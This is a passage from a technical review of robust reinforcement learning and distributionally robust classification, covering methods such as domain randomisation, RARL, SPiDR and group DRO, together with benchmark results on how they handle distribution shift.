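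Fickinger and colleagues also bound the gap when the real system is outside the family. If the real transition probabilities are always within total variation distance $\Delta$ of the fitted ones, their proof shows that the real gap is at most the gap in the fitted model plus $2H^2\Delta$, though they state the theorem with a looser factor of 4. The added term grows with the square of the horizon, as it does for robust Markov decision processes. More data cannot reduce $\Delta$ below the error of the best available fit. For the cart, $\Delta$ can be close to 1 if the noise is small, which makes the bound useless. The bound is also limited to policies trained in a model that redraws the settings at every step, whereas domain randomisation keeps them fixed for an episode. The two models are the same only if the fitted spread is zero.

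Engineers could solve the cart's problem by adding the length of the delay to the randomised settings, but only if they suspected that there was a delay. The family would then contain the real cart, and a policy with memory could learn to identify the delay.

### Averages, worst cases and risk aversion

Domain randomisation uses the scenario-average objective, with simulators as the scenarios, and adversarial training uses the worst-case objective. Risk-averse training falls between the two by giving extra weight to simulators in which the policy does badly.

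Suppose 80% of the simulated floors have good grip and the robot must choose one gait for the whole episode. Running is better on average, earning 0.8 compared with 0.6 for walking. Walking is better in the worst case, because running earns nothing on a slippery floor. A risk-averse engineer who averages over the worst 40% of simulators would also choose walking, since half of those floors are slippery and running therefore averages only 0.5 across that 40%. Over the worst 60%, running averages 0.67 and is better again.

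Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to both rewards and safety costs at every step of training. Their method, RAMU, samples several possible transition models and gives more weight to those that give worse outcomes. With one weighting they test, the worst of five models gets about 46% of the weight and the best about 6%, instead of 20% each.

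They prove that this is equivalent to distributionally robust training in which an adversary may reweight the original distribution of models. Training on the worst 40% of floors, for instance, is equivalent to letting an adversary multiply the probability of any floor by up to 2.5. As with the KL sets around recorded demand, reweighting cannot add a model that the original distribution lacks, so the guarantee does not cover systems outside the original family. Adversarial training over the same simulators has the same limit.

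More caution within the family of simulators can even make a policy worse outside it. Suppose the real floor is deep sand, where a walking robot gets stuck and a running one earns 0.5 per step. Averaging produced a running policy, which does better here than the walking policies produced by adversarial training and the more cautious form of risk aversion.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

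Averaging is a particular problem for safety limits. If a policy causes no collisions in nine simulators and one in the tenth, its average is 0.1 collisions. The policy would meet a limit of 0.1 in training, but a real robot that behaves like the tenth simulator would collide every time.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, begin with a bound on the real safety cost that does not require the real system to belong to the family. For a policy $\pi$,

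$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[W_1(P_\xi,P_{\text{real}})\big].$$

The first term on the right is the average cost in simulation. The second is the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real transitions, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $L$ measures how quickly the expected future cost can change with the robot's state.

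As and colleagues add a penalty to the cost at each step, based on the largest mismatch between any simulator and reality. They prove that if a policy stays within the safety limit with this penalty included, it also stays within the limit on the real system. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists, but there may be none if the penalties are too large.

Nobody can compute the real mismatch from simulations alone, so SPiDR estimates it from how much simulators disagree. At each step, several simulators with different settings predict the next state. The method adds up the variances of their predictions, multiplies the total by a constant $\lambda$, and adds the result to the safety cost. As and colleagues show that this can replace the true penalty if the mismatch is bounded and $\lambda$ is suitable. They describe disagreement as a good proxy especially when the real system is close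 to the simulated ones.

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then tested each one in five trials on a remote-controlled race car or ten on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. SPiDR met the safety limit on both robots. Ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots. SPiDR also performed better on the car's main task, because policies trained with domain randomisation often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of performance between simulation and reality. With RAMU, the Go1 completed only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest, but the team used RAMU's default settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed the difference.

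The hardware results are good, but they come from two robots and tasks. As and colleagues also ran six tasks with simulated training and test environments. SPiDR met the safety limit in all six, and domain randomisation met it in none. In one of them, another race-car task, the training simulator left out phenomena present in the test environment, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit. So the penalty can help even when the simulators leave out something important.

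### What agreement between simulators shows

The cart with the delayed motor shows why this protection isn't guaranteed. If the policy commands the cart to stop as it drives towards a wall, every simulator predicts, apart from noise, that it will stop at once, whatever the strength of the motor. Their disagreement is therefore zero. But the real cart carries out the previous command and moves one more step, possibly into the wall. No value of $\lambda$ helps, because $\lambda$ only multiplies the disagreement.

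The penalty might still prevent the crash by slowing the cart down. When the command is $u$, the variance between the simulators' predictions is $u^2$ times the variance of $b$, so the method discourages large commands. A slower cart travels less far in the step before the motor responds. For the real race car, As and colleagues similarly explain that SPiDR's slower policies avoided overshooting. This caution helps when slower is safer, but not for a bicycle robot that needs speed to stay upright.

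Agreement among randomised simulators is good evidence that the varied settings matter little in a given situation, but weak evidence that their prediction is right. Simulators built on the same physics engine all omit whatever that engine leaves out, so adding more of them doesn't help.

Choosing $\lambda$ is also difficult when the simulators share no error. Because the penalty is a variance, it falls to a quarter when the differences between predictions halve, while the real error may only halve. A value of $\lambda$ that works for a wide range of settings may therefore be too small for a narrow range.

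### Fitting the simulator to the policy's needs

A simulator can predict recorded data well and still lead to a bad policy, because the policy may use situations that are rare in the records. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore argue for judging a simulator by how accurately it predicts the value of policies. Their objective is

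$$\min_{\hat M}\ \max_\pi\ \big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big|,$$

where $M$ is the real system, $\hat M$ is the simulator and $V_\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$. If the largest error is $\epsilon$, the best policy in the simulator is at most $2\epsilon$ worse in reality than the best real policy, because the simulator may overrate one by $\epsilon$ and underrate the other by $\epsilon$.

Suppose a delivery robot can use a corridor, which takes 10 minutes, or a ramp, which takes 15. Its simulator has a single setting for drag, $\theta$, and predicts $10+\theta$ minutes for the corridor and $6+2\theta$ for the ramp. No value of $\theta$ gives the correct time for both routes. Of the recorded trips, 99% used the corridor.

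| How the engineers choose $\theta$ | $\theta$ | Predicted corridor time | Predicted ramp time | Largest error | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the records | 0.17 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 8.7 | Ramp |
| Smallest worst-case error | 3 | 13 | 12 | 3 | Ramp |
| Correct ranking of the routes | 5 | 15 | 16 | 5 | Corridor |

The least-squares fit is off by only about a quarter of a minute on an average recorded trip, but it leads the robot to take the ramp every time, and there it is off by nearly 9 minutes. The second method greatly reduces the largest error, but the robot still chooses the ramp and loses 5 minutes, which is within the method's guarantee of a loss of up to 6. The third method has larger errors than the second but leads the robot to the right choice.

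*Sim2Act*, by Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), aims to prevent simulator errors that change the ranking of actions. During training, an adversary gives more weight to large prediction errors, and the simulator learns to reduce them. The adversary's formula does not consider whether these errors change the ranking, so the method serves its aim only indirectly. In tests on supply-chain data, Cao and colleagues report better results than other robust methods under perturbations, with average prediction accuracy almost unchanged. These tests do not show whether the method would work for robots.

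Dann and colleagues prove that engineers can find the policy on which a simulator is most wrong by solving an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's one-step error, as measured by a separate critic. Engineers can then collect real data from the states that policy visits and refit the simulator. Dann and colleagues report that, in continuous-control experiments, this reduced prediction error in the regions that matter for the policy by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

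Their learning guarantee compares the simulator with the best one in the chosen class, so some error remains if every simulator in the class is wrong. For the delayed cart, a policy that seeks out errors would soon find sudden stops, for which the randomised simulators all make the same wrong prediction. Refitting the motor's strength could not remove the error, so the engineers would know that something was missing from the model. To collect this evidence, they would have to run the real robot where its simulator is least reliable, so they would need a place where it can fail safely.

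## How do robustly trained policies perform under shifts they were not trained for?

Running a policy on an unfamiliar system is the surest way to learn how it copes with one. Real trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, so researchers mostly use simulation. They train a policy in one version of a simulator, stop training, change something such as gravity or motor delay, and measure how much reward the policy still earns.

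### Training against an opponent

Domain randomisation varies a simulator's settings at random. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained robots against an opponent. In their method, RARL, one neural network controls the simulated robot and another applies forces to it, for example at the foot of a one-legged hopper. The opponent's reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between the two networks, improving one while the other stays fixed.

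Forces are useful because many modelling errors act like forces. Suppose a robot's torso has mass $m$ in the simulator but $m+\Delta$ in reality. If $F$ is the upward force on it, $a$ its upward acceleration and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, then

$$(m+\Delta)\,a=F-(m+\Delta)\,g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\,a=F-m\,g-\Delta\,(g+a).$$

The real torso therefore moves like the simulated one with an extra downward force of $\Delta(g+a)$. The simulated hopper's torso has a mass of 3.53 kg, so when it isn't accelerating, 10% more mass is equivalent to an extra 3.5 newtons and 40% more to 13.9. An opponent that can push on the torso with up to 5 newtons covers the first error but not the second, so the maximum force serves as the radius. Pinto and colleagues warn that a very strong opponent makes training unstable.

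An opponent can reproduce the effect of a mechanism that the simulator leaves out. The cart whose motor responds one step late moves by $u_{t-1}$ instead of $u_t$, as if it had no delay but also received a push of $u_{t-1}-u_t$. Changing the motor strength could not reproduce this effect, but an opponent that can shift the cart by up to 0.5 per step can, as long as consecutive commands never differ by more than 0.5. The best possible policy against the worst such opponent would have a guarantee for the real cart. RARL does not provide that guarantee, because alternating training may find neither the worst opponent nor the best response to it.

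Pinto and colleagues trained 50 RARL policies for each of five simulated tasks and compared them with policies trained by the same learning algorithm without an opponent. Under standard conditions, the best RARL policy scored 7 to 8% higher on two tasks and about the same on the other three. RARL policies also kept more of their reward when mass or friction changed. The experiments did not include domain randomisation.

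### A benchmark with 273 shifts

Until recently, most teams tested their robust methods on tasks and shifts they had chosen themselves. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Gymnasium* that such tests can be narrow or tailored to the method. They built a shared set of more than 60 tasks, with optional disturbances to what a robot observes, what it does and how its environment responds. Two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, lost reward quickly as the noise increased, especially when the noise appeared only after training. But the tests of robust methods also included the disturbances during training, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar shifts. Even so, one method designed for changing dynamics did much worse when the dynamics changed.

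In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) address unfamiliar shifts more directly. They implemented 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones. Some learn online, by acting in a simulator, and others learn offline, from a fixed set of records. In the main tests, they trained policies on the unmodified task, apart from any variation the method itself adds, and introduced the test shifts only after training.

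The benchmark has 273 test settings. Of these, 220 change one thing at a time in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Another 44 compare different kinds of shift on the hopper, and the last 9 belong to tests of combined shifts. For these tests, Chen and colleagues trained each method five times from different random seeds and ran 20 episodes per setting. To compare tasks, they convert the average reward $\bar R$ into a score,

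$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are fixed reference values for each task. On the hopper, these are the rewards of a random policy (−20) and an expert one (3,234), so a policy that earns 1,607 scores 50.

Chen and colleagues group the 220 settings into four levels of severity. For a walking robot, for example, gravity changes by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the strongest. Robust methods' average lead over standard ones shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest, and both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew.

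The domain-randomisation method in these tests varied most physical settings by only 10% during training. The mildest test shift is therefore at the edge of that range, and the other three are mostly outside it. Across all the robust methods, the average advantage shrinks as shifts grow but does not disappear.

A robust policy's advantage over a standard one can shrink even when both lose the same share of their performance, so a smaller advantage doesn't prove that the robust policy lost a larger share. If the robust policy scores 60 and the standard one 50, a shift that halves both scores cuts the difference from 10 points to 5.

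### How much of the advantage comes from robust training?

Each robust method modifies a standard learning algorithm, and some of these algorithms are better than others. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the robust methods with the average of all six standard methods, and also compare each robust method with the algorithm it modifies. The table shows the average gains in points, with 95% intervals for the second comparison.

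| What the robust methods change | Gain over all standard methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Methods in second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online: the learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 |
| Online: the training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 |
| Offline: the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 |
| Offline: the training data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 |
| Offline: a generative model of future states | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 |

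The three methods in the last row all build on the same strong algorithm, which accounts for about three-quarters of their 9.8-point advantage. The headline figures of 10.3 and 5.1 come from the first kind of comparison, so they probably overstate the benefit of robust training itself.

Even the second comparison is not always like for like. Two of the online methods, ATLA and ATLA-SA, train a policy against an opponent that falsifies its observations. They trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for PPO, their base algorithm. Chen and colleagues kept the budgets ATLA's developers had used. ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which could help it under a shift for the same reason that memory helps in domain randomisation. The intervals in the table account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of tasks, so the gains on a new set of tasks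 could fall outside them.

### Does a method do best on the shift it was designed for?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the shift a method was designed for does not reliably predict where it will do best. Their online results only partly support this. ATLA-SA, designed for false observations, did best of the online methods under observation shifts, but also under action shifts. Domain randomisation, designed for changes in dynamics, did best under those, but also under delays. The best offline method varied with the kind of shift. Nearly all of these comparisons use the hopper, so the rankings could change on another robot.

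Combined shifts caused much larger losses. When Chen and colleagues changed several things at once, the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, both scored less than half as much as under normal conditions. On the hopper, a delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds cut the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. On an arm that pushes an object to a target, moving the target lowered the score by about a quarter.

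These losses don't measure robustness alone, because a shift can also make the task harder for any policy. In the pushing task, the combined shift multiplies the damping of the arm's joints by a factor between 0.02 and 1,800. At the upper end, even a policy trained for that exact arm might barely move it. When mean demand fell, most of the newsvendor's loss came from having fewer customers rather than from ordering the wrong amount. To measure how much a policy loses by being trained on the wrong model, a benchmark would also need a policy trained for each shift, to compare with the original policy under that shift.

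### Opponents or random simulators?

RobustRLlib includes both RARL and domain randomisation, but its results don't separate the effects of the two. The domain-randomisation method that did best under changed dynamics builds on SAC, while the two versions of RARL build on PPO and a related algorithm. Methods like SAC, which reuse old experience, generally scored higher on the benchmark's walking tasks, so the lead may be due to SAC rather than domain randomisation.

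Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, provide a more direct comparison while testing a method of their own, RAPO. It trains on a collection of simulators and gives more weight to the ones in which the current policy is likely to do badly. If $\rho_k$ is the initial weight on simulator $k$ and $h_k$ is the policy's estimated value there, the new weight is proportional to

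$$\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k}.$$

With $\beta=0$ the weights stay unchanged, as in domain randomisation. With a very large $\beta$, nearly all the weight goes to the worst simulator. For two equally weighted simulators with values of 10 and 8, $\beta=0.5$ gives the simulator with value 8 73% of the weight. RAPO also uses a robust Bellman equation with KL sets, which makes the policy more pessimistic about each action's outcome.

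In one experiment, a simulated drone had to move a payload hanging from a cable along a set path. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test under unfamiliar conditions used a 0.5 kg payload and a 1 m cable, with random disturbances up to twice as strong. The comparison also included EPOpt, which trains on the simulators where the policy does worst.

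| Method | Tracking error, familiar conditions | Tracking error, unfamiliar conditions | Crashes, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no robust training) | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

Domain randomisation crashed about half as often as RARL and tracked the path slightly better. Kim and Sreenath likewise report that, on a two-legged walking robot, domain randomisation reduced but did not prevent the losses outside the training range, while RARL was unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a likely reason: RARL's opponent can learn faster than the robot and apply disturbances too aggressive for the robot to learn from.

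RAPO's perfect crash record is less impressive because Kim and Sreenath say they used only 20 episodes. A method that crashes 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20 without a crash. (Rates of 12% and 16% are impossible with exactly 20 episodes, so they may have averaged over several trained policies.) However, the tracking errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which probably makes the other four methods look better than they are.

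With RAPO, the walking robot trained on masses from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal and kept most of its reward at 0.5 and 1.5 times normal. RAPO's KL guarantee does not explain this result either, because neither reweighting nor a KL set can generally add a mass that the training simulators lack.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the test. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), RARL performed fairly well under random noise in the robot's actions. A method that trains against a group of opponents performed better in a harder test, where the experimenters trained a new opponent to attack each finished policy.

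### High scores and broken safety limits

Chen and colleagues also tested five methods on a simulated arm that opens a drawer. All five build on PPO and trained on the same amount of experience. The team trained each method three times and tested it under 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as a stiffer drawer or a longer delay. Domain randomisation and SPiDR, which adds a safety penalty where simulators disagree, both succeeded in about 99.6% of episodes. But SPiDR kept the total strain on the arm's joints within a set limit in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation exceeded the limit in every episode.

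A benchmark that reported only success would have rated the two methods as equal. SPiDR was trained with the joint budget as a constraint and domain randomisation without any safety constraint, so the comparison doesn't show that SPiDR's penalty caused the difference. Domain randomisation may have failed for the same reason as the newsvendor who left a contract charge out of the profit formula. Testing SPiDR with the budget but without the disagreement penalty would separate the two effects. SPiDR also exceeded the budget in 16% of episodes, which is compatible with its theory because the theory limits average cost, not the cost of every episode.

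When a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid received its policy's commands late, the two policies with the highest rewards under other shifts kept it upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. SPiDR had the best survival rate.

RobustRLlib and SPiDR probably share an author, Laixi Shi. SPiDR lists an L. Shi and an A. Wierman as authors, and Laixi Shi, the last-named author of RobustRLlib, wrote Robust Gymnasium with Adam Wierman. The overlap is clearer in Robust Gymnasium, where Laixi Shi co-wrote the method that did best on robot-arm tasks with shifted objects, and Shangding Gu, also on the benchmark team, co-wrote the one that did best on a walking task with safety limits. Such overlap is common in a small field and is no evidence of bias, but a test by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

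### Small changes that cause large losses

The last robot in RobustRLlib runs a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Chen and colleagues further trained $\pi_{0.5}$, a model from Physical Intelligence, to use two robot arms to insert a battery into a computer mouse. They tested it in simulation under eight shifts. At the strongest levels, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance when gravity changed but only 33% when the camera images were blurred.

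Measured by pixel differences, the damaging blur altered the images by only 13%. A change in brightness altered them seven times as much but barely reduced performance. An ambiguity set based on pixel differences would therefore have to be very large to include harmless changes in brightness, while a much smaller set could include the damaging blur.

This test provides no evidence about robust training, since it used a single policy with no robust method. Chen and colleagues also scored the policy by how closely its joints followed recorded demonstrations, so the 95% figure doesn't mean that it inserted the battery 95% as often. The test's one useful link to reality is its range of simulated delays, which the team chose to include milder and more severe cases than the typical 83-millisecond delay recorded on the real robot.

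Language-model agents can also do worse under a shift that looks smaller. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents received requests in different languages and had to call software tools. The agents often chose the right tool but filled in its fields in the user's language when the software expected English. GPT-5's error rate was 13.5% in English, 28.5% in Chinese and 20% in Igbo. All five models tested made more errors in Chinese than in Igbo, although far less Igbo text is available for training. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

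### Can a benchmark confirm a guarantee?

Suppose an engineer tests a policy $\pi$ in $n$ settings $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from an uncertainty set $\mathcal Z$. If $V_\pi(z)$ is the policy's value in setting $z$, then

$$\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}V_\pi(z)\ \le\ \min_{i\le n}V_\pi(z_i).$$

The worst test result is therefore at least as good as the true worst case. A result reliably below the certified value would disprove the certificate, but after any number of good results, an untested setting could still be worse.

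A search can find more damaging observation errors than random tests do. Gu and colleagues gave a large language model a description of a walking task, along with the robot's current state and reward, and let it choose false observations to send to the policy. These reduced PPO's reward more than random noise from the same range did.

Random testing can support the weaker claim that a policy probably fails in only a small share of settings if it passes enough tests drawn at random from them, as with the factory's 59 simulated days. The 273 settings in RobustRLlib do not support this claim, because Chen and colleagues chose them deliberately. Their mix of shifts may differ from what a robot encounters in use, which may be mostly mild shifts or the same severe one every day.

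None of these studies compares a certified value with the outcome on a real system. Most of the methods don't produce a certified value, and RARL's reward against its opponent doesn't count as one, because a stronger opponent could lower it. To make the comparison, an engineer would have to publish the uncertainty set and the certified value before using the policy, then record how often the real average fell below that value. The SPiDR team's trials on a race car and a four-legged robot came closer than these benchmarks, because they checked a safety limit on real hardware. But the team only estimated the mismatch between simulator and hardware, so it had no certified value to check.

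## Does distributionally robust training protect classifiers under real shifts?

A classifier gives each input a label, such as "high income" or "low income" for a row of census data. Ordinary training picks the classifier with the lowest average loss on a set of labelled examples. Distributionally robust training picks the one with the lowest worst-case average loss over an ambiguity set. For one popular type of ambiguity set, the two methods often pick the same classifier, and in those cases robust training gives no extra protection when the data change.

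### When the robust objective changes nothing

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied $\phi$-divergence sets, which reweight the recorded examples. Classifiers are usually judged by error rate, which assigns a loss of 1 to each mistake and 0 to each correct answer. To raise the average loss, an adversary moves weight from correct answers to mistakes. Favouring some mistakes over others gains nothing because they all have the same loss, and since $\phi$ is convex, raising their weights equally uses the least divergence. The worst-case error rate therefore depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate $p$. With $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$ and radius $\delta$, it is $p+\sqrt{\delta\,p(1-p)}$ until it reaches 1, the same formula as for a machine's breakdown risk under a $\chi^2$ set. This rises with $p$, so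 the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error.

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two diagnostic classifiers, and 10% of its patients are children. The table uses $\delta=0.5$.

| Classifier | Error, adults | Error, children | Error overall | Worst case, any reweighting of patients | Worst case, any mix of adults and children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
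| A | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 31% | 10% |

Ordinary training and robust training with the $\phi$-divergence set both select A, although A would do very badly in a children's hospital. The same kind of set changed the newsvendor's order because two orders with similar average profits can have very different variances. But the variance of a classifier's mistakes is always $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its error rate, so classifiers with similar error rates have similar variances.

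The argument assumes that only the error rate matters. An error rate is hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a smoother loss that also measures how confident each wrong answer was. Hu and colleagues prove that, for standard losses of this kind, the conclusion still holds if the data are unlimited and the model can represent any function. Robust training then has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the original distribution. With limited data and a limited model, robust training can give a different classifier, but ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more, could produce the same one. A steeper loss mostly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

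The other premise is that the adversary can reweight every example separately. If it can change only the mix of adults and children, the worst case for A is 50% and the hospital should choose B. The less powerful adversary is more useful here because the restriction exposes a weakness that A has and B doesn't.

Hu and colleagues tested robust training on eight datasets with linear classifiers. They grouped examples by label or by sub-category, giving twelve comparisons, and measured the worst error rate when the mix of groups shifts within a fixed radius. Robust training without groups did worse than ordinary training in nine comparisons, while robust training with groups did better in eleven. On census data, the grouped method cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. These tests used exactly the shifts that the grouped method had trained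 for, so they confirm the theory but don't show how often such shifts happen.

### Group DRO and the need for regularisation

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the idea to neural networks. Their ambiguity set contains every mixture of $m$ known groups. The worst mixture always puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the objective is

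$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g\le m}\ \mathbb E_{P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ are the network's parameters and $P_g$ is the distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in group $g$. Training on only the worst group at each step is unstable, so their algorithm, group DRO, keeps a weight $q_g$ on each group and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the network's loss on the example and $\eta$ is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
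3. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Groups on which the network does badly get more weight in training. If the loss is convex, the worst-group loss of the network averaged over $T$ steps approaches the lowest achievable value at rate $1/\sqrt T$. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

The team used three tasks in which a clue that usually points to the right answer can mislead. In Waterbirds, the network sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of the training photographs show the bird against its usual background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the network identifies blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. In MultiNLI, it decides how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" usually signal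 a contradiction. The table shows accuracy on new data for the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training, strongly regularised | Group DRO, strongly regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Without strong regularisation, group DRO helped on only one task. A large network can memorise its training data, including all 56 waterbirds on land, which brings even the worst group's loss close to zero. The robust objective then has almost nothing left to improve, although the network still fails on new waterbirds on land. Regularisation stops the network from fitting every example, either by penalising large parameters (for the two image tasks in the table) or by ending training early (for MultiNLI). Ordinary training then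 fits the rare group poorly, while group DRO keeps that group's loss down.

The rarest group has very few training examples, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This gives small groups more weight in training, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

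A simpler method than group DRO is to show the network every group equally often. After tuning, this balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% with ordinary training to 88.0% on Waterbirds, and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%, so balancing alone achieved most of the gain on images. On MultiNLI, however, balancing did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

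### What if the groups are wrong?

Group DRO depends on someone choosing the right groups. Suppose the hospital's records list two sites instead of patients' ages, and 10% of the patients at each site are children. Classifier A then has an error rate of 9.5% at both sites and B has 10%, so group DRO chooses A, as ordinary training does. If the records contain no newborns, no mixture of the recorded groups includes them.

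Mislabelled groups affect the choice of classifier less than they affect the worst-case guarantee. If half of the patients recorded as children are really adults, A's error in that group appears to be 27.5% instead of its true 50%, but B still looks better. The hospital would switch to A only if fewer than about 11% of the patients recorded as children really were children, which is hardly better than the share that random labelling would give.

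Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA after replacing the correct attribute, gender, with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and adding four irrelevant attributes such as smiling. This increased the number of groups from 4 to 64. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still well above the 37.8% achieved by ordinary training. Lipstick is closely related to gender in photographs of celebrities, so a less closely related attribute would probably have worked less well.

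When nobody has recorded the groups, an algorithm can try to find them. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) does this for TabPFN, a pretrained model that labels a new row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows. In the paper's simulation, two common groups made up 90% of the labelled rows and two rare groups the other 10%, while all four were equally common in the test data. TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% on the worst one. For a typical row from a rare group, 23% of the model's attention went to labelled rows from the same group.

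Kim and colleagues cluster the model's internal representations of the training rows within each label, treat the clusters as groups and run group DRO. This changes only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. Afterwards, a typical row from a rare group gave 56% of its attention to its own group. They also report substantially higher average worst-group accuracy on five benchmarks than the original model or other robust methods that don't use group labels. Group DRO is therefore still useful with current models, but this evidence only covers shifts in the proportions of fixed groups.

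The data within a group can also change. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) allows for this and reports better results than ordinary training, ordinary DRO and group DRO on census data with a changed mix of education levels. The classifier from ordinary training was right 55% of the time on average and 8% of the time on the worst group. Hu and colleagues' linear classifier was right about 85% of the time on a version of the same dataset without the shift, so either this shift was very damaging or the baseline was weak.

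### When the link between features and labels changes

Researchers distinguish several kinds of shift. *Drift Happens* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. In concept drift, that relation changes, so the same input can call for a different label. Many papers on tabular data call this a $Y|X$-shift, because the distribution of the label $Y$ given the features $X$ has changed.

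Suppose 80% of people with a certain education and job have a high income in one state, but only 40% do in another. A company trains a robust classifier in the first state, using an uncertainty set that allows this share to be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The worst-case error for these people is 60% if the classifier predicts "high" and 100% if it predicts "low", so robust training picks "high", as ordinary training would. In the second state, this prediction is wrong 60% of the time. The guarantee holds, because the true share is in the set and the error is within the 60% bound, but a coin toss would be wrong only 50% of the time.

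Groups don't solve this problem either. If the company had data from both states and treated them as groups, predicting "high" would still have the lower worst-case error, 60% against 80%. The company would need a feature that tells the states apart, or one that explains the difference, such as the cost of living. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) tries to make up for missing variables by encoding each row with a language model, which can also take in background information about the place. The paper considers 7,650 shifts between places in three census datasets and warns that data from the old place may reveal little about the new one.

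Such changes seem to be common. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets with natural shifts and found that $Y|X$-shifts were the most common kind. The same four researchers then studied DRO methods in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025). They found that robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones and that their performance varied a lot with the type of shift. The type of model and the tuning mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

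This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it is discouraging for general-purpose DRO on tabular data. It is consistent with the gains from group DRO, because a method can protect the worst group when group proportions change and still fail when the relationship between features and labels changes. Empirical studies also often find that methods that look for relations shared across several data sources don't consistently beat ordinary training, according to *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025).

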